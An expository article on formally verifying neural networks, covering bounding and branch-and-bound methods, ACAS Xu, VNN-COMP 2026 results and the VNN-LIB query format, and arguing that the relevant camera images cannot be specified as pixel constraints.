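# Verifying neural networks on images when the input domain is stated in pixel values

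## What a verifier is asked, and a case where the question can be written down

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim about every input in a given set, usually an infinite one, or to find an input that violates it, whereas testing runs the trained network on only a finite list of inputs. Engineers want such proofs for aircraft, cars and robots, where a network that does well on average on a test set can still cause harm through one rare wrong output.

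A proof covers only the set of inputs specified before the search began. An engineer can specify that set in a few lines for a network that takes five flight measurements. But a camera image consists of thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows how to specify which combinations of them the camera will produce. The proof techniques are much the same in both cases, so it helps to learn them first on a case where the inputs are easy to specify.

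### The problem and its vocabulary

Treat the network as a function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. The verification problem is to decide whether

for every x in D, f(x) lies in S.

D is the input domain and S is the set of acceptable outputs. In practice, people write these sets as conditions. The precondition defines which inputs are under test, and the postcondition defines what their outputs must satisfy. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. One counterexample refutes the claim, but checking inputs one by one can't prove it, however many pass, so a verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs at a time.

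An image enters this scheme as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, one brightness per pixel; a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. A classifier computes one score per class from this list and outputs the class with the highest score. The most common property for such networks is local robustness, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define in the usual way in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. Given a reference image and a small number ε, the precondition admits every image in which no pixel value differs from the reference by more than ε, and the postcondition requires the original label's score to stay above all the others.

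Verifiers answer "SAT" or "UNSAT", which confuses newcomers because the query is the negation of the property the user wants. "SAT" means that a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT" means that none does. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so the answer is SAT. That answer doesn't show how common violations are. On a grid with steps of 0.01, they counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. One can read this as a probability of failure only if every point of the domain is equally likely to occur.

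A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A tool can fall short on either count and still be useful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes SobolBox, a tool that samples the input domain and searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples. Its counterexamples can be confirmed by running them through the network. Its "holds" verdicts rest on output ranges that may be too narrow, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound.

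Rounding complicates soundness because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic with limited precision. An input whose output is very near the edge of the postcondition can fall on one side in the proof and on the other in the running program. The 2026 competition therefore reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. It allowed no tolerance on the input condition, since that would enlarge the domain.

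### Bounding and splitting, by hand

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common nonlinear step in these networks. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). At most one of the two terms can be positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its largest value is 1. Let the postcondition be y ≤ 1.5, which is therefore true.

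The fastest way to prove such a property is interval bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron has the same output range. Adding the two ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, and since 2 exceeds 1.5, the method neither proves the property nor finds a counterexample. The range is a correct over-approximation, containing every value y can take and some it cannot. It includes the extra values because the method treats the two neurons as though both could reach 1 together.

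So the verifier splits the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes its input through and the second returns zero, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ − x₂ < 0, the roles swap and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole domain and both satisfy y ≤ 1.5, which completes the proof. The verifier must apply the sign constraint to both neurons, using the fact that the second's input is the negative of the first's. If it applied the constraint only to the first neuron, it would again get an upper bound of 2.

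Better bounds can avoid the need to split. Instead of a range, the verifier can bound each ReLU from above with a straight line. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1. Unlike ranges, the lines preserve information about how neurons depend on shared inputs.

They are not always enough. If the second neuron's input is changed to x₁ + x₂ − 1, the true maximum of y is still 1, but ranges give a bound of 2 and lines give 1.5, so neither proves the postcondition y ≤ 1.2. Splitting on the first neuron lowers the bound to 1 in the half where x₁ < x₂, which proves the postcondition there. In the other half the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier has to split again, on the second neuron. Then y is either 2x₁ − 1 or x₁ − x₂, and neither exceeds 1.

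Branch-and-bound applies this procedure systematically. In Ren and colleagues' version, the verifier computes a margin for the whole problem, which is the smallest amount by which the over-approximated outputs satisfy the postcondition. In the first example with ranges, the margin was 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 before the split and 0.5 in each half. If a case has a positive margin, the property holds there. If the margin is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU whose sign is not yet fixed, creates one case for each sign, and adds both to a queue. When the queue is empty, the property holds for the whole problem. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed sign, the network is a linear function there, so the property fails if the margin is still negative.

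A verifier can also split the input domain by cutting an input's range in half. This works well with two or five inputs. With 3,072 pixel values, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so tools for image networks mostly split on neurons.

### How hard the problem is

Splitting on neurons can also produce exponentially many cases, since a network with K undecided ReLUs has up to 2ᴷ combinations of signs. Good bounds prune most of the tree in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. There is reason to expect none, because deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. An algorithm that always answered this question quickly would also solve thousands of scheduling and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

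One of the competition's benchmarks shows why verification can be hard. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks with one hidden layer. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the clauses, and the other half produces a positive number unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. (For one variable, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.) An input that passes both halves is a satisfying assignment, so a verifier that always answered quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

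Counting the counterexamples is harder still. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is complete for #P, the counting counterpart of NP, and use a randomised estimate for networks of realistic size. These worst-case results don't give the running time for any particular network, but they explain why verifiers have a time limit and why "unknown" is a normal answer.

### ACAS Xu

The standard example of a question that an engineer can write down comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System, which advises an aircraft how to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. A prototype stores its decision rule in 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made these networks their test case, and they have served as a benchmark ever since. Each network takes five inputs:

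- the distance to the intruder, in feet;
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading;
- the intruder's heading, again as an angle from the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second;
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second.

Two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. That network outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

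Katz and colleagues drew up ten properties. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. Its precondition has three parts:

- distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres);
- own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second;
- intruder's speed ≤ 60 feet per second.

The two angles may take any value. The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Lower scores are better, so this limits how poorly the network can rate leaving the aircraft alone. It does not require the advice to be "clear of conflict", because another score could be lower.

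The precondition is easy to write because each input has a meaning and a unit. A pilot can read the three inequalities, picture the encounter and argue about whether 60 feet per second is the right limit. Almost every point within the bounds is also an encounter that could happen, or at least one that people can imagine, because any distance in the range can occur with any angle. A proof over the whole box therefore spends little effort on meaningless inputs. A counterexample consists of a distance, two angles and two speeds, so an engineer can tell whether it describes a danger or just a curiosity. The proof assumes, without checking, that the distance fed to the network is the actual distance.

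Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a classical algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. The algorithm solves the linear part of the problem first, then repairs the violations one by one, splitting on the sign of a neuron's input only when repair keeps failing. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes this as solving the linear constraints eagerly and the nonlinear ones lazily, and calls the procedure sound and complete. The older approach gives a general-purpose solver two alternatives for every neuron from the start. Reluplex avoids enough of that work to handle networks about ten times the size of those verified before.

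The original runs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues repeated them with modern tools. They checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all of them. The properties hold in 139 cases and have counterexamples in 47. On the first property, which holds for all 45 networks, the tool PyRAT took less than three seconds per network.

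Each of these answers concerns only one decision at one instant. Determining whether an aircraft that keeps following the advice stays clear of the intruder requires analyzing the network and the aircraft's motion together.

### What the tools could do in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. In 2026 it ranked thirteen tools on 3,373 questions in its regular track, using hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. α,β-CROWN, built by a team led from the University of Illinois, came first, answering 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. It combines line-type bounds like those above, computed on graphics processors, with branch-and-bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it also won the year before. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new.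 Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months, and it answered 3,108 questions without a recorded error. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next, with scores well below the top two.

The overall share flatters the state of image verification, because it includes many small networks with few inputs. The benchmarks on images look like this:

| Benchmark | Network | Numbers per image | Questions | Best share answered |
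|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% (α,β-CROWN) |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89.0% (Vibecheck) |
| VGGNet-16 | convolutional network, 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% (α,β-CROWN) |
| Vision transformers | two small transformers, 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% (α,β-CROWN); 100% claimed by ACT |
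| Traffic signs | networks with mostly two-valued weights, 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80.0% (α,β-CROWN), all counterexamples |
| YOLO | object detector with a reduced backbone | 8,112 | 72 | 91.7% (α,β-CROWN) |
| Certified training | convolutional networks trained to ease proofs | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet pictures | 60 | 63.3% (α,β-CROWN) |

The VGGNet-16 result covers a network of 138 million parameters with every question answered, but the properties start at changes to a single pixel, and a question with one free pixel is small however large the network is. The shares for CIFAR-100 and the transformers understate what verifiers can do, because the proposers had removed the questions that a basic version of the bounding method could already settle. Except for a few benchmarks that vary a camera's position or an image generator's settings, all of these results concern small changes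 to the pixels of particular pictures.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, got a perfect score on the transformers, which is hard to believe. No other tool scored above 61.5% on them. The benchmark's proposers had removed pictures for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A tool that wrongly answered "holds" every time would probably not be penalized. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the regular track. This doesn't prove that its 200 answers on the transformers are wrong, but 61.5% is the safer estimate of what the field can do.

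Errors affect more than one tool. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that the judges marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN lost points once, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hard-to-find counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, solvers should provide a checkable proof with each "holds" verdict. Until they do, a user who relies on such a verdict also relies on the verifier's code being correct.

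### What one can put into a query

A verifier can only answer a question that its input format can express. VNN-LIB is the common format for these questions, and version 2.0 appeared in 2026. For the first worked example, the core of a query consists of three assertions, where X is the input and Y the output:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
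(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The last line is the negated postcondition, so "UNSAT" means that y ≤ 1.5 holds throughout.

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, and had no precise grammar, so tools disagreed about which files were valid. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal grammar and gives every query a mathematical meaning. A query can now declare several networks, or several uses of the same one, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and can refer to the values inside a hidden layer. It must also state the type of number it uses, which makes the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic explicit.

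The gain is easiest to see on ACAS Xu. A monotonicity property compares the network's outputs on two different inputs, so the query must use the same network twice. The 2026 competition posed 50 such questions in the new format, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Under version 1.0, people worked around such limits by altering the network. For one benchmark, whose postcondition relates the output to the input, the proposers added a connection that copied the input to the output side, so the network being verified was no longer the one that would be deployed.

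VNN-LIB 2.0 still has no terms for what an image shows, such as a road or a shadow. Its assertions compare sums, differences and products of individual numbers, joined by "and" and "or". They can state that each of an image's 3,072 values lies between two given bounds. They cannot state that there exists a scene which the image depicts, because the language has no quantifiers such as "there exists". Anyone who wants to restrict the domain to pictures of roads must first express that restriction as arithmetic or as another network.

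### Operating conditions and safe states

Safety engineers describe where a system may be used in terms of real-world conditions rather than pixel values. The operational design domain lists the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as road type, weather, light and speed. For a lane-keeping system, these might be "dry motorway, daylight, below 110 km/h". Within those conditions, the system's state consists of the physical variables of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as position, heading and speed. A safe operating state is one from which the system stays within its safety limits for as long as the stated conditions hold.

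That last definition covers the system's whole future, not just its output at one moment. The usual way to prove that a system meets it is to find a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves once inside. The second requirement, called forward invariance, holds if the next state from every state in the set is also in the set, so the verifier only has to check a single step. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests both requirements on control tasks with two to six state variables. The proposers merge the controller, the equations of motion and a network that marks out the safe set into one network, which the verifier checks over a bounded region of states. Three tools settled all twelve instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

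Here, as with ACAS Xu, the network's inputs are the state variables, so a limit on speed in the operational design domain becomes a bound on one input, and a set of safe states is a set of inputs. With the lane-keeping camera, the inputs are pixel brightness values. Speed, daylight and distance from the lane's centre affect those values, but a precondition cannot bound them directly because they are not inputs.

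## Why the relevant images cannot be written as constraints on pixels

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network that Audi built for automated driving. The network takes a camera image of the road and returns the car's next waypoint and the orientation the car should have there. They wanted to show that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right, which is a weak requirement that any driver would understand.

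As a query for a verifier, it reads

for every x in B, f(x) is not "strongly left",

where B is the set of all pictures of a road that bends strongly to the right. The postcondition is easy, since it only limits how far to the left the waypoint may lie. The trouble is B. The verifier needs it as arithmetic on pixel values, and Cheng and colleagues call that "practically impossible". For ACAS Xu, the same step took one inequality per input. The Audi network has no input called "curvature".

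Such a formula is possible in principle but practically impossible to write. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per value can take 256³⁰⁷² forms, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. B is a finite subset of these, so a long enough list would describe it, but nobody knows which pictures to put on the list without showing each one to a person. Cheng and colleagues assume that the set is unknown but that an oracle, such as a human, can say whether any single image belongs to it. That is enough to label training data, but a verifier can't use a judge who sees one picture at a time. If curvature were an input, an engineer could define "strongly" with a number, but people sorting photographs will disagree about borderline cases.

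### Two blanks in the query

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, make the argument with pedestrians. They want to prove that a car detects and avoids every pedestrian in any image that contains some, whatever the weather or the camera angle. With what anyone can write down today, the query becomes

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x)),

or "for every x in an unknown set, f(x) has an unknown property". The unknown set is the input domain, as in the steering example. The property Φ is unknown because checking whether the network found every pedestrian requires knowing how many there are in the picture and where they stand, and no formula can read that off the pixel array.

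In the steering example, the postcondition is the same for every picture in B, so it doesn't need to refer to the scene. Other postconditions require the output to match the scene. For example, "The reported distance to the lane centre is within 20 centimetres of the true distance" refers to a true distance, and x has no entry for it. Sometimes the picture doesn't even determine the ground truth. At low resolution, a pedestrian and a life-size poster of one can produce the same pixel values, and then no function of those values can be right about both scenes.

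Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that a formula describing the relevant images would make the network unnecessary. If a formula were true of exactly those pictures that contain a pedestrian, a program could detect pedestrians perfectly, without any training, by evaluating the formula on each picture's pixel values. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) reach the same conclusion about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The formula would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear, and anyone who had it could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

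This circularity argument has limits. In most of computing, a specification is much easier to write than a program that meets it. "The output contains the same items in ascending order" specifies sorting without describing how to sort. The argument works for perception because the missing piece is a condition on the input alone, and a computer can directly evaluate any condition written in VNN-LIB. It does not apply to a condition that begins with "there exists". "There is a scene with a pedestrian that this camera would turn into x" provides no method for finding the scene, so it does not provide a detector. But writing it down requires a mathematical description of pedestrians and of the camera, which *CAMUS* proposes to take from a simulator.

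The argument also applies only to exact formulas. A condition that admits every picture of a pedestrian, along with many other pictures, would be a poor detector but might still work as a precondition. The example of a very small camera shows how much such a condition can achieve.

### A camera with three pixels

Suppose a camera with three pixels in a row points at a black wall with one bright bar. The bar fills exactly one pixel, so the camera can produce three images: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1).

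The simplest precondition is a box, which gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound. Each of the three pixels is 0 in some picture from this camera and 1 in another, so the tightest box containing all the camera's pictures lets every pixel range from 0 to 1. That box is the whole pixel cube, the set of all possible arrays of pixel values. It includes the all-black picture (0,0,0) and the all-white picture (1,1,1), neither of which the camera ever produces.

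A better precondition is the convex hull, which consists of the three pictures and all their blends. It requires that no value is negative and that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. This excludes all-black and all-white, whose sums are 0 and 3, but still allows uniform grey, with each pixel at one third, and (½, ½, 0), which looks like two dim bars. Adding more linear inequalities can't remove these blends without also removing one of the three pictures, because any set defined by linear inequalities joined with "and" that contains the pictures also contains all their blends. An exact precondition has to list the pictures as separate cases joined with "or".

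Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the extra pictures. Suppose the network is y = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, which returns the bar's correct position in all three pictures.

| Precondition | Extra pictures it admits | Is y between 1 and 3? | Is y within 0.1 of 1, 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | all-black, all-white and many more | No: all-black gives 0 | No: all-black gives 0 |
| Convex hull | uniform grey, two dim bars and other blends | Yes | No: (½, ½, 0) gives 1.5 |
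| List of three cases | none | Yes | Yes |

The hull is inexact and still proves the weaker property. It fails on the sharper one because of a picture that will never occur.

Engineers face the same choice even with a single input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes an input that means "Yes" at 0.0 and "No" at 1.0. Joining the two values with an "or" would be exact, but verification requires much more computation as the number of options grows. So people usually let the input range over the whole interval, and the proof must then also cover meaningless values such as 0.005.

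For the three-pixel camera the list has only three entries, but it grows quickly with the number of pixels and objects. With n pixels and one bright dot there are n pictures, and with k identical dots there are n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k!. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, that makes:

- 784 pictures with one dot;
- 306,936 with two;
- 80,007,984 with three;
- about 2.4 trillion with five.

A person who judged one three-dot picture per second, day and night, would need two and a half years to judge them all. If each dot can have any of 255 brightness levels, there are about 20 billion two-dot pictures. In the published version of their paper, Girard-Satabin and colleagues give 19,650 possible samples for a toy problem with 7 by 7 pixels, which is the number of ways to place at most three white pixels.

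An engineer doesn't have to list the relevant images if a short formula describes them exactly. For dots, the formula is that every pixel is 0 or 1 and the values add up to k, though a verifier would still have to work through the cases. We can write this formula because somebody invented the dot world and knows its rule. The lack of a known rule for photographs of roads is therefore a more basic problem than the length of the list.

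### Why a single pixel value means so little

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) writes the network's input as h(s, ξ), where s is the state of the system, ξ stands for environmental factors such as lighting and weather, and h is the camera. If the network reads the state directly, as with ACAS Xu, h returns s. With a real camera, h mixes the state and the surroundings into an array with far more entries than the state has variables.

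As a rough model, suppose a pixel's value is the amount of light on a surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects, which is 80% for white road paint and 10% for asphalt. In full sun, where the light is 1, paint gives 0.8 and asphalt gives 0.1. In a shadow with one eighth of the light, paint also gives 0.1, so that value can mean either bare road in the sun or a lane marking in the shade. If the camera doubles its exposure, both become 0.2. If the car drifts a few centimetres sideways, the edge of the marking moves into the next pixel, and the value in full sun drops from 0.8 to 0.1 although nothing on the road has changed. Bounds on this pixel wide enough to admit one stretch of road in every permitted light and position will also admit most other scenes.

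Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash of a partially self-driving car, after which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The pixel values of the two were presumably close, even though the ground truth differed. Images with the same ground truth can also have very different pixel values. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, see this as the main difficulty with image classification, which has no formal specification "in the usual sense". They use the label a human would give as the standard. That label should stay the same when the camera angle or lighting changes, even though such changes can alter nearly every pixel value.

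Constraints that compare pixels, instead of bounding them one by one, can allow for changes of light but still don't isolate the relevant images. In the calculation above, paint is eight times as bright as asphalt in both sun and shade, so the constraint "these pixels are at least five times as bright as those" still holds when the light changes. But sunlit asphalt is also eight times as bright as shaded asphalt, so the edge of a shadow satisfies the constraint too. The constraint must also name the pixels it compares, and the marking moves across the picture as the car moves. The engineer can add cases for lane positions, shadows, worn paint, wet roads and glare, but that amounts to programming a lane detector by hand, and every forgotten case either excludes relevant images from the proof or admits irrelevant ones.

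### Richer languages

Nothing in VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the query language by Roy and colleagues, helps anyone write down B. Many researchers have blamed the query language, and their complaint was fair. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that verification research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, mostly local robustness, and that the original VNN-LIB reflects this. It repeats an earlier call for more expressive languages, which it describes as urgent. Version 2.0 has since met part of the complaint.

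The clearest example is Vehicle, a language that can express much more than VNN-LIB because it has quantifiers, reusable definitions and a way to load datasets from files. Cordeiro and colleagues print part of a Vehicle specification for a network that reads handwritten digits. Its `validImage` condition requires only that each of the 28 by 28 pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so random noise is a valid image. Vehicle lets an engineer name the set of relevant images, but the engineer still has to know which images belong in it.

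Researchers call the set of inputs that a network will meet in operation the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues write that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image. Training sets hold anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a query, so Vehicle and the CAISAR language can read them from a file. This makes the regions easier to specify, but leaves open whether a new image will fall into one of them.

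*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to missing vocabulary, which it calls the grounding problem. Writing "every pedestrian" in first-order logic requires a predicate "pedestrian", but a pixel array contains only raw sensor readings, with no such predicate attached. The paper proposes accepting other kinds of specification, provided that they formally define a set and that a program can draw inferences from them. One candidate is the deformable part model, which describes an object as an arrangement of parts that can shift relative to one another. An engineer can inspect such a model and argue about it, which is an advantage over a neural network. But developers still train part of it on examples, so it can miss whatever the examples lack.

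A language with quantifiers could define the relevant images exactly, as the set of all x such that x = h(s, ξ) for some permitted state s and permitted conditions ξ. But nobody has a formula for h, which would have to cover the lens, the light, the road surface and everything that may stand on it. The definition therefore replaces an unknown set with an unknown function, though the function is easier to approximate because people know a good deal about optics and build simulators.

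### Specifying the whole system

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had raised the question of what the specification of a learned module could be. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, answer that engineers should specify something else. If a network performs a perceptual task that mimics human perception, they consider a formal specification of that task "very hard, if not impossible". The car as a whole has a purpose that one can state precisely. For an automatic braking system, they write

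G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and Δ is the smallest safe distance. The formula means that whenever the vehicle is moving, it is more than Δ from every obstacle. The variables x_AV and x_env are positions in the world, so the formula contains no pixels and needs no definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

This fills one of the two blanks in the *CAMUS* query. The property Φ is now about distances, and the ground truth is available because the state contains it. The other blank, the input domain, remains, though the formula no longer shows it. Whether the car brakes in time depends on the network's report, which depends on the picture, so a proof must cover every picture the camera could deliver at each point of the approach. If the proof allows any pixel array, there will probably be one for which the network reports an empty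 road, and in the proof the car then hits the obstacle. The proof therefore requires a description of which pictures go with which positions, and the braking formula does not contain one.

Seshia and colleagues concede much of this. Some of them had earlier derived constraints on the network's input from the requirement on the whole car, and they say these constraints guide the search for counterexamples but do not amount to a specification of the network. They also sketch a requirement at the level of scenes. If R is a function that renders a scene description as a picture, then the outputs f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) should be similar for any two similar scenes s and s′. R plays the same role as the camera function h, and they add that characterising both the space of scenes and the rendering still needs much work. Their proposal seems right about what to require of a car, but it does not settle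 what a proof may assume about the pictures. Settling that requires either a model of the camera or a contract that limits how far the network's estimate may lie from the true state.

### Letting a second network stand in for the formula

Xie and colleagues propose to replace the missing formula with another network. They train a specification network g for one narrow job, such as detecting stop signs, and then ask the verifier to prove

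if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is a valid constraint on pixels because a trained network computes its output by arithmetic on its inputs. To exclude meaningless pictures, they also use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. A large difference between a picture and its reconstruction suggests the picture is unlike the training data, so the condition admits only pictures with a small difference.

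Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks. One property required f to name a class whenever g detected that class. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every run that finished. For traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the property for every network, which they suspect is due to the low resolution. These classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the specification networks had three layers of five. When they used the autoencoder to select the images and required confident classifications, every run on both datasets ended in a counterexample.

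The value of such a proof depends on the mistakes that g makes. If g classifies a patch of noise as a stop sign, the verifier may return that noise as a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect and discard. Missing a real stop sign is worse, because the image then falls outside the precondition and the proof can succeed whatever f does with it. In the extreme case, a g that always outputs "no" makes the property true of every f. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. This should make shared mistakes rarer, but the number that remain is still unknown.

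Cheng and colleagues also use a learned classifier, one that reads the driving network's late layers instead of the pixels. They state that this requires assuming that a classifier that is perfect on its training data is perfect on every other input. If that were true of a stop-sign classifier, it would be the flawless detector of the circularity argument, and the manufacturer could install it in the car. Using a learned classifier g can still be partly defended, since g may be too large or too slow for the car, or its yes-or-no task may be easier to get right than the full task of f. In that case, a proof that f agrees with g wherever g outputs "yes" is useful evidence. But the proof only relates the two networks, and whether it also holds for actual stop signs depends on how well someone has tested g.

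### Asking for less

The remaining option is to verify a network against a partial specification. Software engineers routinely prove partial properties of programs, and Seshia and colleagues list several that researchers have formulated for neural networks, but not all of them carry over to images. Monotonicity, for example, requires that if a bank's network grants a loan to one applicant, it also grants one to another who earns more and is otherwise the same. This property is easy to state because income is a named input with an obvious order. Images can be ordered by brightness, but there is no reason to require a car to steer further left when the image is brighter.

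Semantic invariance fits images better. It requires, for example, that the answer to "is there a car in this picture?" stay the same when the car moves or changes size. Stating this for all pictures requires specifying which pixel arrays show the same scene with the car in another place, which takes the same missing knowledge as B. The property is also weak on its own, since a network that always answers "no car" satisfies it.

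Local robustness avoids the difficulty by starting from one picture that a person has labelled, which largely explains why the field has spent so much effort on it. Seshia and colleagues find it useful for exposing weaknesses in networks but insufficient by itself, because some misclassifications matter far more than others and the property doesn't distinguish between them.

The convex hull in the three-pixel example provides the best case for partial specification. A proof over a set that contains B also covers B, and the circularity argument does not apply, because a loose over-approximation of the pedestrian pictures does not detect pedestrians. If the postcondition is weak enough, the extra pictures may do no harm. But the engineer must be sure that the larger set contains all of B. With three known pictures, anyone can check that by hand. For road images, checking it requires the same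 knowledge of B that was missing at the start, unless the set is so large that nothing could lie outside it, like the pixel cube, which contains every array the camera can deliver.

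## What happens when every pixel may take any value

The pixel cube contains every image the camera can deliver, so a proof over it would hold in fog, with a cracked lens, or after someone tampered with the image file. The precondition takes one line per pixel value, and nobody would have to check during operation whether an image is in the cube.

Take a car that only ever drives clockwise round an oval test track. Every bend goes to the right, so its camera network should never steer far to the left. As a query, this is

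for every x with all values between 0 and 1, f(x) is at most 10 degrees to the left.

A good network satisfies this property on every relevant image but almost certainly violates it somewhere in the cube. For example, the cube contains the mirror image of every photograph from the track. The road bends left in these mirror images, so a network that has learned to follow roads should steer left.

Some properties do hold over the cube. If the software limits every steering command to at most 10 degrees left, the property above is true whatever the network computes, and no verifier is needed. Verifiers can also cover a whole input domain when the inputs are few and meaningful, like the two to six state variables of the safe-set benchmark. With images, a proof over the cube runs into four problems.

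### Arrays that are not pictures

Nearly all of the cube is noise. If the 3,072 values of a small colour image are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their average brightness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289/√3072, or about 0.005. Fewer than one such image in ten thousand has an average outside the range 0.479 to 0.521, but photographs of a road at dusk or a snowfield do.

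The network computes an output for every possible array of pixel values, so a classifier assigns a class to every point in the cube. It also gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1. If confidence stayed low on meaningless inputs such as noise, the system could use it to recognise those inputs and ignore the classifier's answers.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) found that classifiers can be highly confident about images that people can't recognise. It tested two trained classifiers, LeNet, which reads handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A program repeatedly made random changes to images and kept, for each class, the image with the highest confidence so far. In one version, the program started from noise and changed pixels independently. In the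 other, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes and repeated shapes.

On digits, both the pixel-by-pixel version and the patterned version reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. The pixel-by-pixel version was less successful on AlexNet, where the median over classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The patterned version reached a median of 88.11% on AlexNet after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part occupied by that class's training images, and an array deep inside the region gets high confidence however little it resembles those images.

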